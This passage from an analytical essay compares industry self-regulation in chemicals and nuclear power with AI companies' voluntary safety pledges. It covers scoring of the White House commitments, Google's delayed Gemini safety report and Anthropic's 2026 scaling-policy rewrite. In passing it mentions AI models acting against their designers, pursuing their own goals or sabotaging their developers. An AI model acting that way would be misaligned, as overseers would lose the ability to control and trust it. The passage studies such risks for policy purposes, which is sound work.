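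The method also assumes that a cleaner process developed in New Jersey doesn't make it cheaper to clean up in Louisiana, which is doubtful for plants with the same owner. But in the Dow example, if the assumption is false, Responsible Care would look better than it was, because the Louisiana plant would improve for a reason other than membership. That would not explain why members' plants polluted more.

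The codes covered more than emissions. The programme was a response to an accident, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* that accidents cost the American chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Nash describes a study of 16 mid-sized members, all of which had introduced audits of the companies that transported their chemicals. A handful had stopped using distributors that fell short. Responsible Care did change behaviour, but the clearest changes were in what members demanded of other companies.

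### When outsiders began to check

The distributors felt this pressure and started their own scheme in 1991. Chemical manufacturers were each auditing them differently under Responsible Care, and the distributors were tired of so many audits. Their association therefore made a single outside check compulsory. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused an outside review of their written policies, and after 1998 it expelled nine that refused an on-site inspection. It would not name the companies publicly.

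A distributor that failed the check could lose its suppliers, whereas a manufacturer faced almost no consequences for neglecting Responsible Care. Nash suggests that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners. The distributors' record supports this as far as enforcement goes, but when she wrote, nobody had yet studied whether the distributors had become cleaner or safer.

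Responsible Care changed after the study of its emissions. King's later account for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, says the industry resisted the findings at first, then replaced the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a way to discipline companies that did not comply. By 2002 a new management system had replaced the old codes, according to the industry's reply in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* records that independent certification became compulsory for all participants in 2005.

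After that, a company could no longer use the badge without an outside audit. This makes it harder to join just for appearances. But the auditor certifies a management system, so in principle a company can pass and still pollute more than its competitors.

King thinks the reforms helped. He cites his own research, in which participants had become more likely to have management systems that were reducing the generation of toxic chemicals. He puts this cautiously, but he also takes some credit for the reforms he is judging. He adds that the programme raised chemical firms' share prices by reducing public concern about the dangers of chemical production. Investors would gain from this even if the public were no safer.

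### How nuclear operators inspect each other

INPO sends a team to each American nuclear plant about every two years. The team includes INPO staff and people on loan from other plants. They watch the plant's staff work, question them and report their findings to the company's management. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Reviewers who run control rooms themselves are unlikely to be swayed by a well-written manual, and they may take good ideas back to their own plants.

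Once a year, the companies' chief executives meet and see each other's ratings, with names attached, but the public doesn't see them. The operators also insure their plants through a company they own together, which considers the ratings when it sets premiums. A poor rating therefore embarrasses a company in front of its peers and costs it money.

INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can order an operator to shut one down. Rees, who wrote the best-known study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), later called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO usually keeps its findings from outsiders, but it can involve the agency when a company will not listen. By the time King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice chosen to give the NRC its assessment of a member, and in one case the agency ordered a shutdown.

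The best-known test of the system was the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. For years INPO had criticised how the company ran the plant, without getting the changes it wanted. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room.

The company drew up a recovery plan, and INPO reviewed it. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company a severe letter that put much of the blame on its senior management. The company's chairman and president both left that year, and the plant restarted in 1989.

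INPO's inspectors had recognized that the plant was badly managed, but its management could tolerate their criticism as long as it stayed private and the reactors kept running. The NRC's order closing the plant made the problem expensive, because the utility had to replace the electricity. After that, management could not easily ignore INPO's opinion of the recovery plan. The NRC benefited too, since INPO could criticise a company's leadership more freely than an agency that has to show which rule the company broke.

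### The case for secrecy, and what it costs

The usual argument for keeping inspection reports secret is that people speak more openly to a colleague than to a newspaper. A shift supervisor may admit to a visiting engineer that his crew skips a check, but probably not if the remark could turn up in a lawsuit. In 1992 a federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument when it let the NRC withhold from a campaign group reports that INPO had provided voluntarily, partly because the industry might otherwise stop supplying them.

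A secret report can still make a plant safer if it reaches someone who can act on it. INPO's findings go to the other operators, the insurer and, when INPO chooses, the regulator. Before 2002, reviews of Responsible Care members went to the company under review, which could ignore them. Both industries kept their findings from the public, so publicity alone can't explain the difference in their results.

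But the people who lived near Peach Bottom had no way to learn about INPO's criticism during the years when management ignored it, or to judge whether INPO was too patient. Under a secret scheme, the public has to trust the inspectors instead of the company, which is reasonable only if an independent authority can check the inspectors' work. In the nuclear industry, the NRC does this by carrying out its own inspections.

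### How much credit INPO deserves

Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents, and some of the evidence since 1979 supports him, such as a sharp drop in emergency reactor shutdowns. But the NRC also tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning after Three Mile Island. Operators gained experience too, and they had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns regardless of INPO.

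Researchers could compare Responsible Care members with the many chemical companies that did not join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that nearly all firms in a concentrated industry tend to join a programme at the same time, which makes its effect hard to identify. Every American nuclear operator belonged to INPO, so there are no similar plants outside it to use as a comparison.

The absence of another serious accident is weak evidence that INPO worked, as a trouble-free year is for an AI model's safety. If 100 reactors each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident per year, the chance that all of them got through ten years without one would be about 37%. If INPO made them ten times safer, that chance would rise to about 90%. Rees instead bases his case on how INPO changed the way people worked, which he could observe directly. I find that fairly convincing as evidence that INPO helped,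 but it doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

### Does a shared reputation make companies police each other?

People in both industries believed that an accident at one company would hurt the others. Chemical makers shared a bad reputation and still did little about the worst polluters among them. Their industry is a counterexample to the popular argument that expecting shared harm is enough to make companies watch one another.

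Suppose that fifty companies run reactors and one of them is careless. Its plant adds a 1 in 100 chance per year of an accident that would cost each of the others $500 million. That is an average loss of $5 million a year for each of them, or $245 million for all forty-nine. Inspecting the plant and forcing it to improve would cost $20 million a year. No company will pay that alone to save $5 million, but if they all share the bill, each pays about $400,000. A shared reputation therefore gives them a reason to set up a joint inspectorate, provided that they can make everyone contribute.

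Now suppose they could instead spend $10 million a year on advertising that convinces the public such an accident could never happen at the other plants. This would protect their reputation just as well at half the cost, but leave the careless plant as dangerous as before. King and Lenox make this point by comparing the chemical industry with fishermen. Overfishing leaves fishermen with fewer fish whatever their reputation, whereas pollution hurts chemical companies mainly through their reputation, which a trade association can try to repair directly.

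A shared reputation, then, leads companies to actually police each other only if fooling the public is harder than fixing the problem. Companies must also be able to inspect each other's plants, which is easier when they don't compete, because a rival's inspector might learn trade secrets or have an interest in writing a harsh report. Regulation limited competition between the utilities that ran American reactors, so they had less to fear from such inspections.

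A company that gets a bad report must also be unable to simply leave. A chemical company could leave its trade association and go on making chemicals, whereas a nuclear operator that left INPO would have had to explain itself to its insurer and the NRC. King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result. They compared just two industries, which also differed in many other ways, so this is only a plausible hypothesis. But it also fits the distributors, who accepted outside inspectors when their suppliers could stop selling to them.

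Like nuclear operators, frontier AI developers are few, and a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all. However, they compete hard for the same customers and researchers, and no American agency licenses their models as the NRC licenses reactors. If they are to audit one another through an association such as the Frontier Model Forum, someone outside the industry will probably have to impose the sanctions.

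## The pledges AI companies made to governments in 2023 and 2024

AI companies made safety promises to the White House in July 2023 and to the British and South Korean governments in May 2024. Neither set of promises included penalties. A company that broke one risked bad publicity and perhaps a stricter law later.

### Eight promises to the White House

On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House fact sheet from that day, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight commitments.

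The companies pledged to have their own staff and independent experts attack each system before release to find dangerous flaws, a practice called red-teaming. They also pledged to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to help outsiders find and report weaknesses. Finally, they pledged to guard their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

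The companies hoped the other four commitments would earn the public's trust. They promised to mark AI-generated content so that people could recognize it, publish reports on what their systems can and cannot do, study risks to society such as bias, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. All of them said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

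The July version applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so a company whose new model only matched the best existing one did not have to publish a report on it under the pledge. For the September group, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Neither version established who would check compliance. In PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), the Associated Press noted that some commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

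### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues took the wording of their 30 yes-or-no indicators directly from the commitments. They gave a company a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. They ignored leaks and press reports. Scoring all 16 companies required 480 decisions.

Two of the researchers scored every case independently and agreed on 363, or about 76%. The whole team then settled the rest. They blame much of the disagreement on ambiguous wording, although some companies also documented their work in more detail than others. That much disagreement between two trained researchers, even after the team had broken the promises down into small pieces, is a poor result on the test of precision.

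One indicator concerns employees who might steal a model. The companies had promised "a robust insider threat detection program", as strong as the protection for their most valuable trade secrets. To earn the point, a company had to show that it ran such a programme for its models or AI services. Anthropic earned it because its safety policy mentions an insider risk programme. The researchers found no evidence for OpenAI, and nothing that clearly covered Google's Gemini or Amazon's Nova models. Nvidia and Salesforce scored zero because, although both offer their customers protection against insider threats, neither clearly disclosed using it for its own AI.

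Anthropic's point also rests on the company's own account of its programme, which nobody from outside inspected. The criterion left out the word "robust", and an outsider could hardly have judged robustness from a policy document. A point therefore shows that a company says it does something, not how well it does it.

### What the scores were

OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of the 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The average was about 52%.

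| Commitment | Number of indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Reporting of weaknesses by outsiders | 2 | 34% |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

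The average for marking content was 92% partly because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images and automatically got full points. The other eight averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment. Without this commitment, the overall average would fall to about 46%.

No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for AI education, but the researchers thought it covered only what AI can do, not its nature, limitations and impact. This was a strict reading, but of all the commitments, this one would have done the most to make it easier for citizens to learn about AI. In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, the difficulty of learning is what lets firms get away with a weak standard.

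Wang and colleagues give the average as 52% in the conference version of their study and 53% in a longer version. In the longer version, the company scores in the text add up to 252 of 480 points, or 52.5%, while those in the detailed table add up to 256, or 53.3%. Of the four extra points, one belongs to Scale AI and three to Palantir. Palantir gets full marks in the table for protecting the weights of frontier models because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop any. With those three points, the average for weight security is 23% and ten companies score zero. Without them, the average is 17% and eleven companies score zero, as both abstracts report.

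A difference of one percentage point hardly matters. But the White House had asked a data-analysis firm to make the same promises as OpenAI, so the researchers had to decide whether a company can keep a promise to protect something it doesn't have. They recommend that future commitments fit each company's business.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the September group. The July signatories had slightly more time to document their work, but both groups had over 15 months. Wang and colleagues think it more likely that the July companies already worked in ways that suited the commitments. Six of the seven belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, and they averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. Signing early therefore seems to have mattered less than being a large developer with safety staff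 and plenty of documents to publish.

Dirtier chemical companies were more likely to join Responsible Care. These scores can't show whether careless AI companies were also more likely to sign, because the study includes only signatories. It also has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show how much the companies changed because of their promises.

### What a company's silence means

Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish evidence of what they did. A company could therefore keep its commitments privately and still score zero. It may have a good reason not to publish, since a detailed description of how it detects theft could help a thief.

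The researchers counted silence against the companies anyway. The companies had made their promises in public and said they supported transparency. Scoring only what they published also let each company control its own score. For each indicator on weight security, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, which suggests that the others could disclose more without harming their security. And if silence counted as compliance, a company could get full marks by publishing nothing.

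Some zero scores are stronger evidence of non-compliance than others. Apple pays people who find flaws in its products, but its programme did not cover its AI models. The commitment specifically included those models, so Apple does not appear to have complied. Google and Amazon, however, run large cloud businesses, and it would be surprising if neither watched for employees stealing valuable software. The 17% score for weight security is probably better evidence of how little companies disclose than of how badly they guard their models.

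The scores for public reporting are easier to interpret, because a company that reports nothing has not done what it promised. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported tests for severe dangers, such as help with making biological weapons. Five companies reported the results of attacks on their own models, but only two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, also reported tests for severe dangers.

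The researchers scored each company on its flagship model, whether or not that model was powerful enough for the commitments to apply. Some of the companies that reported nothing may therefore not have been committed to reporting anything.

### A deadline: the Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which committed each of them to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. Nine of the companies had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven included Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.

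A company would set thresholds in its framework for when a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. If it could not bring the risk back below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. This goes further than anything in the White House commitments, which required a company to test a dangerous model but not to withhold it.

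The promise to publish does well on two of the four tests. Two strangers could easily agree on whether a company had published a framework by 10 February 2025, and they could check without the company's help. But each company chooses the thresholds in its framework, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. It may keep details secret if it judges that publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". It may also change its approach as long as it gives its reasons in public. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023.

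There was already some reason for doubt when the companies signed. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England, four major developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access.

### Who published a framework

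Ten of the 16 companies that signed in Seoul have published a framework, judging by lists kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists none for Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu or the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Four more companies joined after the summit, and two of them, 01.AI and Minimax, have not published a framework either.

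xAI had only a draft ready in February 2025. It promised a final version within three months, missed that date as well, and published the framework in August.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025 edition) counts twelve of the twenty signatories as having a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR had already counted twelve in March, apparently including xAI, which had only a draft at the time. So hardly any of the late companies caught up in the ten months after the deadline.

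Some of the twelve would probably have published a framework without the Seoul commitments, since several companies had started doing so in September 2023. But others published theirs within days of the deadline, so the deadline probably influenced them.

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks than their early versions, according to the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks. The institute thought the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear rule about who decides. It also noted that legal deadlines were approaching in the United States and Europe, so a framework from 2026 is poor evidence that voluntary promises work.

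### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of "release"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it beat its rivals on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", which made it hard to argue that the model fell outside the White House commitments. Yet Google published no model card, its term for a system card. On 2 April it told Fortune that the documents were "forthcoming", but they were still missing a week later (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

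On 3 April, according to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, who runs the Gemini product, said that this was an "experimental" release, meant to collect feedback from a limited group of users. She said Google had already run its safety tests and would publish the model card when it launched the finished product. But a few days earlier, Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

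The card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. Google had found "significant" improvements in areas such as hacking, but none it considered dangerous yet. It mentioned outside testers but didn't name them.

On 29 August, in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its international promises. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" and argued that labelling a public model experimental did not release Google from its obligations. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), had checked its models (Nolan, 2025, *British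 lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

The two sides hardly disagreed about the facts. The card of 16 April was early if "release" means the launch of the finished product, but if it means the day the public could first use the model, the card was 22 days late and the detailed results 34 days late. Google had promised the White House a report on every major public release within the commitments' scope, but the promise had no deadline. In the Seoul text, the two governments defined "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "deploy".

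Google's reading makes little sense for a release to hundreds of millions of users, though it would make sense for a trial with a few thousand volunteers, where the company may still change the model before most people see it. An "experimental" label doesn't make it harder to get help with a cyberattack from the model, and users who want to know about the dangers need the report before they use it. Google had also finished its tests before the release, so it could at least have published a summary on the same day.

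The complaint about the AI Security Institute is harder to judge. In its statement, Google described the institute's checks as part of its "development process", and many readers would have assumed that the institute tested the model before its public release. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after 25 March. That probably didn't break the Seoul commitments, which ask companies to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and let them send sensitive details to their home government, the US government in Google's case. But the companies had also promised to explain how outsiders, "if at all", take part in assessing risks. Google named the institute and three private testers only after five months and repeated questions, which is hard to reconcile with that promise.

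The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, to commit to a timetable for its safety reports, and to name every outside tester and give the test dates. Outsiders could check a promise like that against public records. The promise would still need a limit on the size of private trials, because otherwise a company could invite a million selected users and say that the public had no access.

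Other companies delayed or avoided reports in the same year. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool. It decided not to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying this was "not a frontier model", since its own reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. OpenAI relied on a narrow meaning of "frontier", as Google had with "release". xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report on it by the end of August.

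### Were the pledges worth having?

The best argument for the White House commitments is that the government got them quickly. The White House invited the heads of four AI companies to a meeting in May 2023, and by late July it had promises from seven. More than three years later, Congress still had not passed a general law on frontier models. Without voluntary promises, the Biden administration would probably have had no commitments from the companies in 2023.

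The companies were slow to act on their pledges, though. Seventeen months after the first signatures, the average signatory could show that it had done about half of what it promised, even counting the points some companies received because they don't generate images or sound. Six of the companies that signed in Seoul had no framework after nearly nine months, though most of them employ enough people to write one.

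The evidence here doesn't settle whether the pledges held off a stricter law. Before the 2024 British election, Peter Kyle, who later became technology secretary, said he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans. According to TIME, it wanted to stay closer to the Trump administration's hands-off approach, which is a different reason from being satisfied with what the companies had volunteered.

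Supporters of pledges also value their flexibility, since companies can try different methods and governments can compare the results. The Seoul commitments allowed this, and METR can now compare twelve frameworks. The White House commitments were flexible in a less useful way. They left open how much red-teaming was enough, so companies could hardly fail, yet they asked every signatory for the same eight things, whether it trained frontier models or labelled data for companies that did.

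Pledges also give critics a standard to judge companies by, and this benefit is the easiest to see in practice. Without the commitments, Wang and colleagues would have had nothing official to score companies against, and the parliamentarians could have called Google's delay unwise but not a broken promise. The pressure may have had some effect, since Google published more in April and named its testers in August. But Google had said from the start that it would publish a card, so the critics may have changed only the timing, if anything.

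Someone also has to hold companies to their pledges, and whether anyone does depends on more than how badly a company behaves. PauseAI UK's director told TIME that his group concentrated on Google because it was close by, with DeepMind headquartered in London. Google had published its report late, while xAI, which is based in the United States, had published none for Grok 4, yet the letter was not about xAI.

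## Anthropic's pledge to pause, and its removal in 2026

In September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, Anthropic promised to stop building or releasing more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind. This promise was the core of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any AI company. Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026. It argued that if one careful company paused alone, less careful ones would take the lead and the world might end up less safe.

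### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The policy covered catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2023) defined as those where a model "directly causes large scale devastation". For example, a terrorist might use a model to make a biological weapon, or a model might act on its own against its designers' intentions.

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Its 2023 models needed only ASL-2. A model that could seriously help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons would need ASL-3, which meant filters against dangerous requests and better protection of the model weights against theft. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic left the higher levels undefined, which it compared to "building the airplane while flying it", and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

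Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the company's "commitment to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to follow the safety procedures for them. Anthropic called this perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally. It also welcomed the British government's support for such policies.

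The summary at the top of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) was just as firm, calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with the same sentence.

A footnote allowed Anthropic to make exceptions to the pledge. The grounds for an exception widened over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research centre GovAI. In 2023 the footnote covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, it applied if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, but said it would invest significantly in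 persuading the US government to act.

Anthropic could also rewrite the policy, and had always said so. Someone who read only the summary would have thought Anthropic had promised to stop, but the footnote allowed it to continue if a rival did.

### What the pledge did before 2026

The pledge had some effect at ASL-3. In its announcement of the 2026 version, Anthropic (2026) says that having to meet this standard led it to develop increasingly accurate filters for dangerous requests and answers. It switched on the ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025, at what it calls a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's. This is the company's account of its own success, but both the filters and the other companies' frameworks exist.

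Anthropic also changed the rules over time. In its log of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short of the first version. For example, it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month interval had ended. In version 2.0 (October 2024), it extended the interval to six months because, it said, the shorter one forced its staff to rush. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing such a small lapse, but it did lengthen the interval after missing the deadline.

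In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to work out the tests for each safety level by the time its models reached the level below. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wanted to steal the model weights, from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Until then it had excluded only insiders working for a state.

Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that the filters mattered more because a trick that defeats them could give many people access to an unguarded model. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month that it declared the standard met. On the test of control over revision, this was a warning that a company under pressure may find good reasons to change a requirement.

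Anthropic's pledge to pause was never really tested, because the company never had to choose between going ahead without a required safeguard and stopping. By February 2026 a test may have been approaching. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a documented case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to be confident of this. Two weeks later it replaced the policy with one that didn't include the threshold.

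The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic was escaping an obligation. On the same day in February, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered much of the same material. It had promised such reports when it launched the previous model.

### What version 3.0 took out

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. In this version, Anthropic removed its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It also removed the safeguards for levels above ASL-3, which it had never defined in detail.

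Anthropic now lists the measures it will take regardless of what its competitors do separately from those it thinks every frontier developer should take. It writes of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy shows both lists side by side for four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new kinds of such weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research.

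Anthropic's own promises differ from its recommendations for the industry on, for example, new kinds of weapons that might kill far more people than COVID-19 did. If a model could help experts create one, Anthropic promises to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on early detection. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which a developer should make a strong case that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to misuse the model or steal its weights. Anthropic thinks this probably requires security at about level 4 on a scale by the research organisation RAND, a level that Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by states. Under its old policy, Anthropic had presented that level as its own future standard.

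Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. The new policy weakens only the company's promises about more powerful models, but the old pledge mattered mostly for those models.

Williams and Freund also noticed that Anthropic had removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy, along with a passage about hacking. Anthropic gave no reason. By June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was listing cybersecurity among the areas where governments should require testing. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026 does not list hacking among the risks that call for an update between regular reports.

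### When Anthropic still promises to wait

In an appendix to version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon. Anthropic will then "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

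In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then wait until its own precautions match or exceed theirs. This promise no longer applies if even one of those competitors is careless.

Under the appendix, Anthropic may go ahead without a delay in the situation that worried people most, a close race against at least one careless rival. If its reasoning depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the board, must approve the risk assessment. Anthropic must also publish how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation.

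Under a third promise, if a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

### Two firms and one pause

An example with illustrative numbers shows why a firm might not want to stop alone. Firms A and B can each hold back a new model until it is safer, or proceed. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 4. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 5, because customers and researchers move to the firm with the better model. If both proceed, each gets 2.

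| A's choice | B's choice | A gets, with no penalty | A gets, with a penalty of 3 for proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 4 | 4 |
| Hold back | Proceed | 0 | 0 |
| Proceed | Hold back | 5 | 2 |
| Proceed | Proceed | 2 | −1 |

Without a penalty, A does better by proceeding, whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if B proceeds. B reasons the same way, so both proceed and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 4 they would get if both held back. If A alone holds back out of conscience, it gets nothing and B releases its model anyway.

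Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 3 on any firm that proceeds. If B holds back, A gets 4 by holding back and 2 by proceeding. If B proceeds, A gets 0 by holding back and −1 by proceeding. Both firms therefore hold back.

The penalty has to fall on both firms. A firm that publicly promises to pause creates a penalty for itself, because it will lose trust if it breaks its word. If only A has made this promise, and the loss of trust would lower its result by 3, A holds back, B proceeds, and the result is 0 for A and 5 for B. Anthropic made essentially this complaint about its own pledge when it wrote that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

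A smaller penalty makes information about B useful to A. With a penalty of 1.5 on both firms, A gets 4 for holding back and 3.5 for proceeding if B holds back. If B proceeds, A gets 0 for holding back and 0.5 for proceeding. A therefore does best by matching B, and trustworthy evidence that B is holding back would be enough to make A hold back too. With no penalty, A would get 5 by proceeding while B held back, so the same evidence would not make A hold back. Anthropic's offer to match careful competitors therefore makes sense only if racing already carries some penalty for it, such as its own concern about safety or that of its staff.

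A firm with a large lead is in a better position to pause. If A is a year ahead, a three-month pause leaves it nine months ahead, so holding back while B proceeds might be worth 3 to A instead of 0. That is more than the 2 it would get by proceeding. The payoff from holding back falls towards 0 as the pause uses up the lead, which is why Anthropic's promise ends when the lead does.

The numbers measure only what the firms gain. If a released model causes an accident, most of the victims will be people outside the firms. They might be safer with one firm racing than with two, even though the firm that stops gets 0. To conclude that stopping alone is bad for the public, Anthropic also has to claim that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. It does so in the policy, saying that responsible developers would otherwise lose their ability to do safety research. That may be true of Anthropic,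 but any developer could believe it about itself.

### The case for dropping the pledge

Anthropic gives three other reasons. The thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

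Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would alarm governments and other developers into acting. But the evidence was ambiguous, so its case was weak. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal discussion of AI safety had made little progress.

Some of the higher safeguards may also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites RAND's finding that level 5 security, which is meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

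Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments. He thinks companies know too little about future AI to choose binding promises well and may end up bound to the wrong ones. Williams and Freund report another argument for the change. Anthropic had a strong incentive to decide that a model hadn't crossed a high threshold, because declaring that it had could force the company into very expensive safeguards or a pause.

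This is probably the best argument against the old policy, because it would apply even to a company with good intentions. People who know that one result will halt their employer's main business may not judge an ambiguous test fairly. But this is also an argument for letting someone else judge the test. Anthropic could have kept the consequence and given the decision to an outside laboratory, as Company B did in the first section's example. Instead, it removed most of the consequence and continued to judge the tests itself.

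### Who believed the pledge was binding

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responded on 1 April 2026 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it wouldn't keep the pledge, and that admitting this early was better than quietly breaking it later. But he also thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other.

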